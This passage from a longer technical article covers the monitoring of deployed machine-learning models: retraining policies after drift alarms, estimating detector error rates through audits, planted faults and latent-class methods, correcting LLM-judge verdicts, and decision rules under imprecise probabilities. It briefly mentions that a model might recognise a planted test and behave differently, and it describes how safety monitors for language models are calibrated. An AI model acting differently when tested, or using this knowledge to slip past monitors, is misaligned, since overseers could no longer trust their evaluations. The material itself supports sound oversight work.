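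All these safeguards take time. With labels 800 cases late, the system needs about 2,690 cases to collect enough labels for retraining and 3,700 for the two trials. If the next drift arrives within those 6,390 cases, the new model is out of date before the system adopts it. The results fit this reasoning. When retraining carried a low penalty, the system did better than simply retraining after alarms on two of the three streams with enough time between changes. On the four streams without enough time, it did worse on three and showed no clear difference on the fourth.

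### When the extra steps were worth their cost

Retrain-Alert-Rollback does not maximise expected utility: it would take exactly the same actions if retraining became a thousand times more expensive. This makes it easy to compare with other policies that ignore costs. If *ρ* is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of one wrong prediction, a policy's score is

correct predictions − *ρ* × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks).

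The score changes linearly with *ρ*, so two policies can score the same at only one value of *ρ*. At *ρ* = 1, on a stream of electricity prices with a sudden change added, Retrain-Alert-Rollback scored 1,225 below plain retraining after alarms. The gap shrank by about 19.5 for each unit increase in *ρ*, so the two policies scored the same at a *ρ* of about 64.

Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted that their system would do best overall on their 13 streams of data. It did not. At *ρ* = 1, frequent retraining or retraining after every alarm had the best score on every stream, once in a tie. The system beat those two policies and doing nothing all at once on only four streams, within these ranges of cost:

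| Stream | Range of *ρ* |
|---|---|
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, gradual change added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, sudden change added | 237 to 961 |
| Electricity prices, corruption and then a sudden change added | 41 to 1,013 |

Below each range, retraining is so cheap that the safeguards are not worth the accuracy they give up. Above it, even a few retrainings cost more than they gain, so it is better not to retrain. Four of the other nine streams had no such range, and the results for the remaining five varied between runs. The four successes come from only two original datasets, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be.

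The system also lost the test designed to show the value of rollback. The researchers corrupted a stream of about 539,000 airline cases subtly enough to evade the input checks, so that only the trials could catch a model trained on bad data. The system rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but it still scored 25,819 below plain retraining after alarms. It had trailed by 28,735 on the same stream without the added corruption, so the deficit mostly reflects an existing weakness on these data, where it trained new models on fewer examples than the other methods did. The test therefore does not isolate the effect of rollback.

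A comparison with a simple policy that takes costs into account is more informative. After an alarm, this policy multiplies the loss of accuracy by the average number of cases between alarms so far, and retrains if the result is at least *ρ*. This extends the one-period threshold over a longer time. For example, a loss of 5 percentage points over 4,000 cases gives 200, so the policy retrains if *ρ* is 200 or less. At a *ρ* of 1 or 10, the policy did better than Retrain-Alert-Rollback on 10 of the 13 streams. At 1,000, it did better on seven and worse on five.

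Two of those five defeats were very large. On the forest-cover streams, the cost-aware policy almost stopped retraining because its estimate of how long the benefit would last was too short, and its accuracy fell to 43% on one stream and 25% on the other. An expected-utility rule can thus do worse than fixed thresholds if its forecasts are wrong.

### Forecasting the benefit of retraining

Regol and colleagues try to forecast that benefit directly. They divide time into periods and define *α* as the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. The cost of a retraining schedule is then proportional to

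*α* × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period.

Only the future error rates are unknown. Some belong to models that do not exist yet, because the operator has to know how well a model trained next month would do the month after. Regol and colleagues estimate the rates from a record of how earlier models performed on later data, which typically covers no more than 10 to 20 models and datasets. Because there is so little data, they use simple methods such as linear regression. The inputs are when a model was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two, and a summary of how much the data have changed.

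The forecast is a range of possible error rates, so each schedule has a range of possible costs. Regol and colleagues compare schedules by a high quantile of that range, which the schedule's actual cost will probably not exceed. This is more cautious than minimising the expected cost, because a schedule with a low average cost but a chance of a very high one can rank below a schedule whose cost varies less.

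They also prove a limit that can settle the matter without any forecast. Let *L* be the largest difference that one period's newer training data can make to a model's error rate. Over *T* periods, the best schedule never retrains more than

*T* − √(*α* ÷ *L*)

times. Suppose the operator plans for eight periods, newer data change the error rate by at most 1 percentage point per period, and retraining costs as much as getting half of one period's predictions wrong. The limit is 8 − √(0.5 ÷ 0.01), or 0.9. Since this is less than one, the operator should not retrain at all, whatever the detector shows.

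The method consistently outperformed existing ones on classification tasks, using five real datasets and two synthetic ones. The researchers also tested it with an incorrect cost ratio, which matters because operators rarely know the ratio exactly. But the method depends on performance changing in a regular way over time, and a record of gradual decline contains little information about a faulty update or a broken data feed. The method also considers only whether to retrain. It is better suited to planning maintenance than to responding to a sudden alarm.

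### When graduated responses pay

In all three studies, the case for holding off on retraining depends on its cost. Regol and colleagues note that retraining after every alarm works well when retraining is cheap, and Sadeghian and colleagues' results support this. As the cost rises, checking first whether retraining is necessary becomes more valuable, until even a successful retraining is not worth its cost.

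The two papers differ on how much the intermediate responses contribute. In Drift2Act, the fallback takes over cases that the model might get wrong, and recalibration corrects the model's stated confidence. In Retrain-Alert-Rollback, an alert leaves the same model in service, and a rollback can only withdraw a model that is still on trial. An operator who can fall back on human review or an older version that is known to work therefore has more to gain from a graduated response than the results on the 13 streams suggest.

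The trial of a new model is harder to justify from these results. Removing the trial usually improved the score when the penalty for retraining was low, partly because the system then retrained more often. On the two forest-cover streams, it retrained 99 times instead of about 60, and the benefit of the extra retraining outweighed the penalty. But these experiments penalize every wrong prediction equally. A trial that exposes a fifth of users to a new model is much more valuable if a bad update could do serious harm.

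An operator also cannot apply the ranges of *ρ* directly to another service, because they depend on how many predictions a model makes while a change lasts. If a service had ten times the traffic and its policies took the same actions, each correct retraining would prevent ten times as many errors, and every break-even value of *ρ* would be ten times as high. Regol and colleagues' *α* avoids this problem because it measures the cost of retraining relative to the errors possible in a whole period. By that measure, retraining is relatively cheap for a model with many millions of users, unless the process is very expensive or likely to introduce new faults.

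## Measuring a detector's error rates when the truth is rarely known

The weekly example uses invented error rates. A real operator has to estimate them, usually without knowing which weeks the model had a fault.

### Why counting alarms is not enough

Averaged over both kinds of fault, the weekly detector catches 67% of faults. If *p* is the base rate, *T* the true-alarm rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

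alarm rate = *p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *F*.

The operator can measure the left side by counting alarms, which gives 8.7% in the example. But the right side has three unknowns, and many combinations produce the same alarm rate:

| Base rate | True-alarm rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of a fault after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 8.7% | 0% |
| 6% | 67% | 5% | 46% |
| 8.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
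| 20% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 20% |

Every alarm is false in the first row and real in the third. In the last row the detector is useless, because it raises alarms equally often with and without a fault. Counting alarms for longer would measure the 8.7% more precisely but would not rule out any row. Statisticians call quantities like these non-identifiable.

An operator who learns the two error rates some other way can solve the equation for the base rate:

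*p* = (alarm rate − *F*) ÷ (*T* − *F*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that judge other models' answers. In the example, it gives a base rate of 3.7 ÷ 61.7, or 6%. If only the 5% false-alarm rate were known, the base rate would still have to be at least 3.7 ÷ 95, or 3.9%, because the true-alarm rate cannot exceed 100%.

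If a detector never raises an alarm, its true-alarm and false-alarm rates are both zero, and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an example from an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the scores from the language model that judged quality. In a set of 220 conversations, that model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed them all.

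### Checking a random sample

The most direct remedy is for staff to find out what really happened in a sample of weeks, including weeks without an alarm. Walter points out in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that in medicine, usually only people who test positive get a confirmatory test. Checking only alarms shows what share of them are real, which is enough for choosing a response to the next alarm as long as the base rate stays the same. It cannot show how many faults the detector misses.

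Suppose a company uses the weekly detector on 20 similar services and has about 1,000 readings after a year, 87 of them alarms. Staff examine every alarm and find 40 faults. They also examine 100 of the 913 readings without an alarm, chosen at random, and find two faults. That suggests about 18 missed faults among the 913, and a true-alarm rate of 40 ÷ 58, or 69%.

This estimate is very uncertain. Two faults in 100 weeks give a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 7.0% for the fault rate in weeks without an alarm, so the true-alarm rate could be from 38% to 95%. The same audit gives a much more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate, about 4% to 7%, because fault-free weeks are common.

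Staff can learn more from the same number of checks if they check suspicious cases more often and correct for this afterwards. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures the share of views going to content that breaks its rules. Each day the system draws a random sample that favours widely seen items with high risk scores. It then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. Poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as every item has some chance of selection. An operator could similarly favour weeks in which the detector's score fell just short of the threshold when choosing which weeks to check.

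Pinterest's measurements correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that such reports are a poor substitute for a random sample. The upper bound on the error rate in Lamaakal and colleagues' system also depends on random checks.

An audit relies on the people or models doing the checking to be right. Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples and compares its labels with those of human experts. When harms are rare, even a very accurate labeller can produce a large share of false flags. If one view in 1,000 breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags one harmless view in 1,000, about half of what it flags is harmless.

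When a detector and its auditors tend to miss the same faults, the data may only narrow the error rates to a range. In an example from *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022), the results of a medical test were consistent with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% each, 95% each, or any point on the line between them.

### Planting known faults

With a 6% base rate, a single service has about three faulty weeks a year, so collecting 60 real faults would take 19 years. Instead, the operator can create faults on purpose, for example by giving a copy of the model corrupted inputs or by running a damaged version on copies of users' requests. The share of these faults that the detector catches is an estimate of its true-alarm rate.

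A detector that catches every planted fault may still miss others. If it misses a share *m* of faults, the probability that it catches all *n* planted ones is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For 60 faults, this probability falls to 5% when *m* is 4.9%, so catching all 60 shows, at 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is no higher than 4.9%.

| Planted faults, all caught | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
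| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single miss among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%. With no misses in *n* cases, the limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, which is known as the rule of three. Zhang and colleagues apply the rule to catches instead of misses. The gate caught none of 23 defects, so its true-alarm rate is probably no higher than 13%.

These limits apply only to faults like the planted ones. Catching 60 damaged updates does not show how often the detector would catch broken data feeds, and staff can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. A model might also recognise a planted test and behave differently in it.

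Staff can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary weeks, but not from planted faults. Suppose they confirm that the model had no fault in 49 weeks of a year, and the detector raised an alarm in two of those weeks. The false-alarm rate is then below 12.3% at 95% confidence, which is under the break-even rate of 16.6%. A year of careful checking could therefore be enough to show that acting on alarms is worthwhile, if the other figures in the example are right.

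### Comparing several detectors

Medical statisticians have methods for estimating a test's error rates when nobody knows the truth in any single case. These methods compare the results of several tests and treat the true condition as a hidden variable, or latent class.

Two detectors can produce four combinations of readings: both raise an alarm, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. The shares of the four must add up to 100%, so they provide three independent equations. There are five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each detector. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that adding a second population with a different base rate provides enough equations. There are then six equations and six unknowns, as long as each detector has the same error rates in both populations.

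| Detectors | Services | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

A single detector never provides enough equations to solve for its error rates, no matter how many services it monitors. The method also works only if the detectors are better than chance, because otherwise the data fit equally well after swapping the labels "fault" and "no fault".

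Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These estimates are close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests had missed in a separate group of 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis.

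Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already tackled a similar problem with errors in patients' records. Their method estimates the probable truth in each case from the observers' current estimated error rates, then re-estimates the error rates from the probable truth, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) adapted Hui and Walter's approach to machine-learning classifiers that receive a stream of unlabelled data.

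The main weakness of these methods is that they assume the detectors' errors are independent once the fault state is known. Hui and Walter thought this assumption reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example uses two skin tests, which fit that description poorly.

The weekly example shows how much correlated errors can distort these estimates. The earlier pair of detectors both react to bursts of harmless traffic, so their false alarms often coincide. Suppose each catches 67% of faults and their misses are independent. Hui and Walter's method would estimate each false-alarm rate at 1.2% when it is really 5%, and the base rate at 11.5% when it is really 6%. The operator would then believe that an alarm from one detector meant an 88% chance of a fault, when the true figure is 46%, and would pause the model even though rolling back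 has the lower expected loss.

More data would not correct these estimates. With six equations and six unknowns, the wrong answer also fits the data perfectly, so there would be no sign of a problem.

With more detectors, there can be more equations than unknowns, which makes it possible to check the independence assumption, but the checks are unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Assuming independence typically overstated the sensitivity of those two tests, by a median of 9 percentage points. The standard checks identified the correlated pair at most 12.1% of the time and wrongly flagged the other, independent pair in 50% to 65% of cases.

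Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for correlation even when researchers are unsure it exists. In one of their simulations, wrongly assuming independence produced 95% intervals for one test's specificity that contained the true value only 8.3% of the time. Treating that test as a perfect reference was worse, because the intervals then never contained the true value. An operator should therefore not treat an imperfect audit as the truth just to avoid the independence assumption.

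Estimating the error rates of correlated judges does not improve their combined verdict much either. Kohli tested Dawid and Skene's method on the panel of nine language models. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent judges would have achieved. Neither this method nor weighting the votes by accuracy closed more than 11% of that gap, even with access to the right answers.

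We can measure the correlation directly on a small set of cases with known answers, as Hossain and colleagues do for their panels of judges. Instead of making a single estimate, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) looks for every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' votes, including sets in which the judges' errors are correlated. For example, when two detectors disagree, one of them must be wrong. Two independent copies of the weekly detector would disagree in 11.5% of weeks, so at least one of the two must have an error rate of 5.7% or more. The true error rate of each is 6.7%. This lower bound requires no labels and no assumption of independence, but it can only show that detectors are bad, since two that always agree may both be wrong.

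### Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Instead of measuring the false-alarm rate of an existing threshold, an operator can choose the threshold to keep that rate below a set limit. Schirmer and colleagues do this for a monitor that reads a safety score at each step of a language model's answer and raises an alarm the first time the score falls too low. They start with *n* labelled examples in which nothing was wrong and count the false alarms, *k*, that each possible threshold would have raised. They then choose the most sensitive threshold for which

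(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1)

is within the limit. With 199 sound examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may raise at most nine false alarms. With fewer than 19 examples, even a threshold with no false alarms would fail the test.

This rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over the possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can still produce a higher rate. A stricter version allows this for at most, say, 5% of sets. If the limit on the false-alarm rate is also 5%, this version needs at least 59 sound examples, by the same arithmetic as for planted faults.

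Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematics problems answered by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and by a small Mistral model, which got 26% right. They also used two collections of conversations and prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The false-alarm rates stayed within their limits throughout. On the mathematics problems, the monitor flagged wrong answers about halfway through, earlier than a more complex method that fits a separate statistical model to each step.

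The same approach can instead limit missed faults, using labelled faulty examples. When the researchers set a strict limit on misses, false alarms became frequent. Guaranteeing a limit on one error rate therefore does not limit the other, and only a better detector can reduce both.

The guarantee assumes the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the cases in deployment. A new version of the model or a change in its users can break this assumption, which is also when the operator most needs the detector. The robot monitors exceeded their target false-alarm rate on new attempts, and the probes in Shire and Kim's tests often exceeded theirs after a model update. Operators should at least recheck the threshold on fresh, sound examples after every update.

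### Correcting a language model's verdicts

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, measure a judging model's error rates on human-labelled cases. They then use the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the share of outputs the judge flags in a much larger set.

This correction remains valid even if faults are more common in the labelled set than in deployment, as long as the judge is equally likely to flag a fault in both. An operator can therefore measure the error rates on a set in which half the cases are faulty. Several other corrections give wrong results when the base rates differ, including prediction-powered inference, which adds the average difference between the human and model labels to the judge's result.

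The correction needs many human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Even with unlimited judged answers, it takes about 200 human labels to estimate the true accuracy to within a range of 10 percentage points.

People could instead use those labels to estimate the fault rate directly, without a judge. This was more precise than using any of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of answers. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge was more precise.

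The rarer faults are, the more accurate the judge must be to improve on the same number of random human checks. By Lee and colleagues' formula, it must be right on at least 95% of both faulty and sound cases if 6% of cases are faulty, and on about 99.9% of both if one case in 1,000 is faulty. The judge is still useful for finding individual faults, even when it is too inaccurate to help count them.

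Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a similar correction to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit. They widen the safety margin to account for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the operator has 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts from a judge with a true-alarm rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. At 95% confidence, the model passes only if its estimated failure rate is below these values:

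| Evidence | Estimated failure rate needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 17.9% |
| 10,000 verdicts, error rates estimated from the 100 labels | 18.8% |
| 10,000 verdicts, error rates known exactly | 24.1% |

The 10,000 verdicts barely improve on the human labels alone, because the operator has only 100 labels to show how often the judge is wrong. Feng and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows the "Oracle Gap". More verdicts would hardly reduce it, so an operator with money for evaluation should spend it first on more human labels.

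## Choosing when the error rates stay unknown

Even a careful audit may leave a wide range of possible error rates. Suppose the operator of the weekly detector knows the base rates and true-alarm rates from the example, but knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 1% and 25%. That range includes both of the earlier switching points, 2.4% (below which pausing is best) and 16.6% (above which ignoring alarms is best), so the operator must choose a response without knowing which is best at the true rate.

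### A prior over the error rate

A Bayesian operator treats the false-alarm rate like any other uncertain quantity. The operator adds a chance node for the rate, draws an arrow from it to the detector's reading, and gives it a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates before any new evidence.

For a single decision, only the mean of the prior matters. If *F* is the false-alarm rate and the model stays in service after weeks without an alarm, the expected weekly losses from the possible responses to an alarm are:

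- continue: 3.20
- pause: 1.68 + 18.8 × *F*
- roll back: 1.95 + 7.52 × *F*
- retrain: 2.18 + 11.28 × *F*

Each loss is linear in *F*, so its average over the prior equals its value at the prior's mean. A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 1% to 25% as equally plausible, has a mean of 13%. The expected loss is then 2.93 from rolling back, 3.20 from continuing, 3.64 from retraining and 4.12 from pausing, so rolling back is best. An operator certain that the rate was 13% would get the same figures.

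The mean false-alarm rate is also enough to work out the posterior after one alarm. With a mean of 13%, the probability of no fault is 75%. Calculating this probability separately for each possible rate and averaging the results with the original weights gives 70%, which is too low. An alarm is itself evidence that the false-alarm rate is high, so the weights have to change before averaging.

The choice of what "uniform" means doesn't change the decision here, though people often object that the word has no single meaning. If the operator spreads the prior evenly over the logarithm of the false-alarm rate, the mean rate is 7.5%. If they spread it evenly over the average gap between false alarms, from 4 to 100 fault-free weeks, the mean rate is 3.4%. Rollback is still best in both cases because both means lie between 2.4% and 16.6%.

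This shortcut is less reliable when several quantities are unknown and related. If an operator knows only how often alarms occur, a higher base rate probably goes with a lower false-alarm rate. The expected loss then depends on how the two vary together, not just on their separate means.

### The same unknown rate every week

Over many weeks, the spread of the prior on the false-alarm rate also matters, because the same unknown rate affects every reading. In the diagram, the node for this rate has an arrow to each week's reading. Each reading is therefore evidence about the rate and changes what the operator should expect in later weeks.

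Suppose the operator starts with the uniform prior and staff confirm that the first alarm was false. A false alarm is more likely if the rate is high, so the mean of the distribution rises from 13% to 16.7%. This is just above the break-even rate, so the operator should ignore the next alarm. An operator who was certain that the rate was 13% would not change that estimate after the false alarm and would keep rolling back.

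The next table compares three priors with the same mean. It shows how much the expected weekly loss would fall if the operator eventually learned the true rate and chose the best response to it.

| Prior | Expected weekly loss now | Expected weekly loss once the rate is known | Gain per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 13% | 2.93 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Uniform from 1% to 25% | 2.93 | 2.81 | 0.12 |
| Equal chances of 1% and 25% | 2.93 | 2.53 | 0.40 |

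All three priors recommend rolling back this week, but they differ in how much it would be worth paying to measure the rate.

In this example, counting alarms would soon show whether the false-alarm rate is 1% or 25%, since alarms would occur in about 5% of weeks in the first case and about 27% in the second. This works only because the example treats the base rates and true-alarm rates as known.

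### Intervals instead of a prior

An operator who has no good reason to prefer one prior to another can instead put only the range into the diagram and calculate what follows from it.

In *Interval Influence Diagrams*, Fertig and Breese (2013) store a lower bound for each probability instead of an exact value. Each upper bound follows from the lower bounds on the other values, because the probabilities of all possible values must add up to 1. Their version of Bayes' rule turns these bounds into bounds on the posterior.

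*Decision Making with Interval Influence Diagrams* (Breese and Fertig, 2013) adds decisions and values. To find an action's highest possible expected loss, the method gives every outcome its minimum probability and assigns all the remaining probability to the worst outcome. To find the lowest, it assigns the remainder to the best outcome. It rules out an action only if the action's lowest possible expected loss is higher than another action's highest. The remaining actions are called admissible.

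The next table applies this method to the weekly detector after an alarm, alongside the exact ranges.

| Action | Exact range of expected loss | Range from the interval method |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 8.4 to 47.0 | 8.4 to 74.9 |
| Pause | 20 | 20 |
| Roll back | 10.7 to 23.2 | 10.7 to 30.7 |
| Retrain | 15.0 to 28.5 | 15.0 to 46.9 |

The interval method gives wider ranges because it stores a separate bound for each fault and loses the relation between the faults' probabilities. After an alarm, changed inputs are 1.5 times as probable as an update fault, whatever the false-alarm rate. The probability of an update fault therefore cannot exceed 32%, but the separate bounds allow it to reach 72%.

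Comparing the actions' ranges of expected loss rules out none of the four. But rolling back has a lower expected loss than retraining at every false-alarm rate from 1% to 25%, so the operator can safely drop retraining. The ranges for these two actions overlap only because retraining at some rates has a lower expected loss than rolling back at others. Pausing, rolling back and continuing remain, because each has the lowest expected loss at some rate between 1% and 25%.

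Breese and Fertig found the same loss of precision in a larger problem, in which an oil prospector chooses a geological test and then decides whether to drill. With exact probabilities, skipping the test was best, and the expected value was 40. They let the probabilities in three nodes vary within a range of 0.05. When they solved the diagram exactly for 1,296 combinations of extreme values, skipping the test was still best, and the expected value was between 34.5 and 51.5. The interval method gave a range of 8.0 to 69.4 and could not rule out any test. For the decision to drill, though, both methods gave the same admissible actions. The interval method is faster because it takes about as much computation as solving the diagram once.

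de Campos and Ji (2012), in *Strategy Selection in Influence Diagrams using Imprecise Probabilities*, use sets of probabilities for a different purpose. They turn each decision node into a chance node whose probabilities are unknown, then have an optimisation program find the probabilities that give the highest expected utility. The solution gives the chosen action a probability of 1. In a hypothetical military planning problem with 11 decisions, this method found a strategy with an expected utility of 156. A faster method that improves one decision at a time stopped at a strategy worth −55.

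de Campos and Ji say that their method extends easily to chance nodes with imprecise probabilities, but they do not work through an example. The extension needs care. If the program maximised expected utility over everything unknown, it would choose the most favourable false-alarm rate as well as the best action. For the weekly detector, it would assume a rate of 1% and recommend pausing after alarms. The operator controls the action but not the error rate, so the calculation has to treat them differently.

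### Rules for choosing from a range

*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing when the probabilities are known only to lie within a range. Some of the rules only narrow the list of actions. E-admissibility keeps an action if it is best for at least one probability in the range. Maximality keeps an action unless a single alternative is better for every probability in the range. In the weekly example, pausing, rolling back and continuing all stay on the list under both rules.

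Other rules usually select one action. The worst-case rule, or minimax, selects the action whose highest possible expected loss is smallest. Minimax regret compares each action with the best action for the same false-alarm rate, and selects the one whose largest possible excess in expected loss is smallest. The next table gives the figures for an operator who sets a policy before reading the detector.

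| Response to alarms | Weekly loss if the rate is 1% | Weekly loss if the rate is 25% | Average under a uniform prior | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 1.33 |
| Pause | 1.87 | 6.38 | 4.12 | 3.18 |
| Roll back | 2.03 | 3.83 | 2.93 | 0.63 |
| Retrain | 2.29 | 5.00 | 3.64 | 1.80 |

The uniform prior and minimax regret both favour rolling back. Rolling back is never much worse than the best response, whereas pausing leads to a very large loss if false alarms are common, and ignoring alarms misses a large reduction in loss if they are rare. The worst-case rule favours ignoring alarms, because this keeps the loss to at most 3.20, the lowest limit the operator can guarantee.

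Minimax regret has its own weakness, since adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the operator could also adopt a policy with an expected loss of 4.1 if the rate is 1% and 2.3 if it is 25%. Its largest regret would be about 2.2, so the rule would not select it. But adding it would raise the largest regret for rolling back to about 1.5 and leave the largest regret for continuing at 1.33, so the rule would now favour continuing.

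The worst-case rule can select an action that is not best for any probability in the range. In Troffaes's example, someone chooses among six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 whatever happens. For every probability in the range, some other bet has an expected payment of at least 2.40, though which one depends on the probability. The worst-case rule selects the certain payment. Maximality also keeps that bet as an option, but E-admissibility excludes it.

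The worst-case rule's result can also depend entirely on the ends of the range, which are often the least certain numbers. If the highest possible false-alarm rate were 16% instead of 25%, the rule would favour rolling back over ignoring alarms.

### The worst case before and after an alarm

Suppose the operator applies the worst-case rule only after an alarm. The highest possible expected loss is then 47.0 from continuing, 28.5 from retraining, 23.2 from rolling back and 20 from pausing. Under the rule, the operator therefore pauses, although applying the same rule before the alarm led to a policy of ignoring alarms.

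The recommendation changes because a different false-alarm rate is now the worst case. Before the reading, the main danger in a policy of pausing is a high false-alarm rate. At a rate of 25%, alarms occur in 27.5% of weeks, so the policy would lose 0.275 × 20 = 5.5 units a week to pauses. The loss from ignoring alarms is 2.32 units a week, in harm that a response could have addressed. This loss is the same at any false-alarm rate, because that rate does not affect how often real faults cause alarms.

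After an alarm, continuing is riskier if the false-alarm rate is low, because the alarm is then probably true. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, alarms occur in only 4.9% of weeks, but continuing after one has an expected loss of 47.0 units. Before the reading, that loss is multiplied by the chance of an alarm, which gives 0.049 × 47.0, or about 2.3 units a week. Once an alarm has occurred, the full 47.0 applies. The same rule therefore bases the policy on a rate of 25% before the alarm and 1% after it.

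An operator with a single prior cannot have this problem, because updating the prior by Bayes' rule ensures that the response with the lowest expected loss after an alarm is also part of the best policy in advance. In this example, minimax regret also gives the same answer before and after an alarm. After an alarm, the largest regret is 3.2 from rolling back, 8.5 from retraining, 11.6 from pausing and 27.0 from continuing.

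*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an even clearer example. Someone must predict a number that is 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0, after seeing a signal whose relation to the number is completely unknown. Before the signal, the best choice under the worst-case rule is to always predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. After either signal, the probability that the number is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the best choice under the same rule is to predict by a fair coin toss. The person therefore knows in advance that either signal will change their mind.

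Critics count this inconsistency against worst-case rules for two reasons. First, it conflicts with a principle closely related to Savage's sure-thing principle: if someone will prefer one policy to another whatever they learn, they should already prefer it. After an alarm, the worst-case rule ranks the policy of pausing above that of ignoring alarms. After a week without an alarm, the two policies require the same action. Yet before the reading, the rule ranks ignoring alarms higher.

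The second reason is that the operator would accept a loss to avoid free information. An operator who knows that they will pause after an alarm faces a worst-case loss of 6.38 units a week with the detector running. Without the detector, they would always continue and lose 3.20. By their own rule, they would accept an extra loss of up to 3.18 units a week to switch the detector off.

Grünwald and Halpern defend the worst-case rule by describing two games against an opponent who chooses the probabilities. The opponent chooses before the detector's reading in one game and after seeing it in the other. The rule gives a consistent answer for each game, and the apparent inconsistency comes from switching between them. The second game suits an opponent who can respond to what the operator has seen. If the detector's error rate is fixed but unknown, the first game fits better, because the rate does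 not change when the alarm sounds. A cautious operator should then set the policy in advance and keep to it.

They also identify a condition, called rectangularity, that prevents the conflict. The set of probabilities must include every combination of a possible alarm frequency with the possible posteriors after each reading. The weekly example does not meet this condition, because the set would have to include a case in which alarms occur in 27.5% of weeks and 81% of them are real. Faults would then occur in about 24% of weeks, but the operator knows that they occur in only 6%. With such cases included, the operator would choose to pause under the worst-case rule both before and after the alarm, but this consistency would depend on cases they know to be false.

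### The dispute over sharp probabilities

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person must have a single, or "sharp", probability for everything that matters to a decision, and this disagreement underlies these rules.

One argument for sharp probabilities comes from Savage, who proved that if a person's preferences among actions meet certain conditions, they can be represented as maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*). Two especially controversial conditions are completeness, which requires the person to be able to rank any two actions or judge them equally good, and the sure-thing principle.

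The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley reject the demand for a single probability. Elga (2010) quotes both in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* before arguing against their view. Levi holds that an exact probability can be unwarranted and arbitrary when the evidence is thin, and Walley holds that a lack of information should make probabilities imprecise. On Levi and Walley's view, an operator who has barely tested the detector should not have the same belief about the next alarm as one who has measured a 13% false-alarm rate over thousands of weeks.

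Supporters of sharp probabilities can reply that the two operators already differ, because one has a wide prior over the error rate and the other a narrow one. This difference affects how quickly they learn and how much they should pay for an audit, but it does not affect a one-off decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* makes the general point that a probability distribution over probabilities reduces to a single probability once someone uses its average to decide. The reply will not satisfy someone who thinks that thin evidence should affect even a one-off decision.

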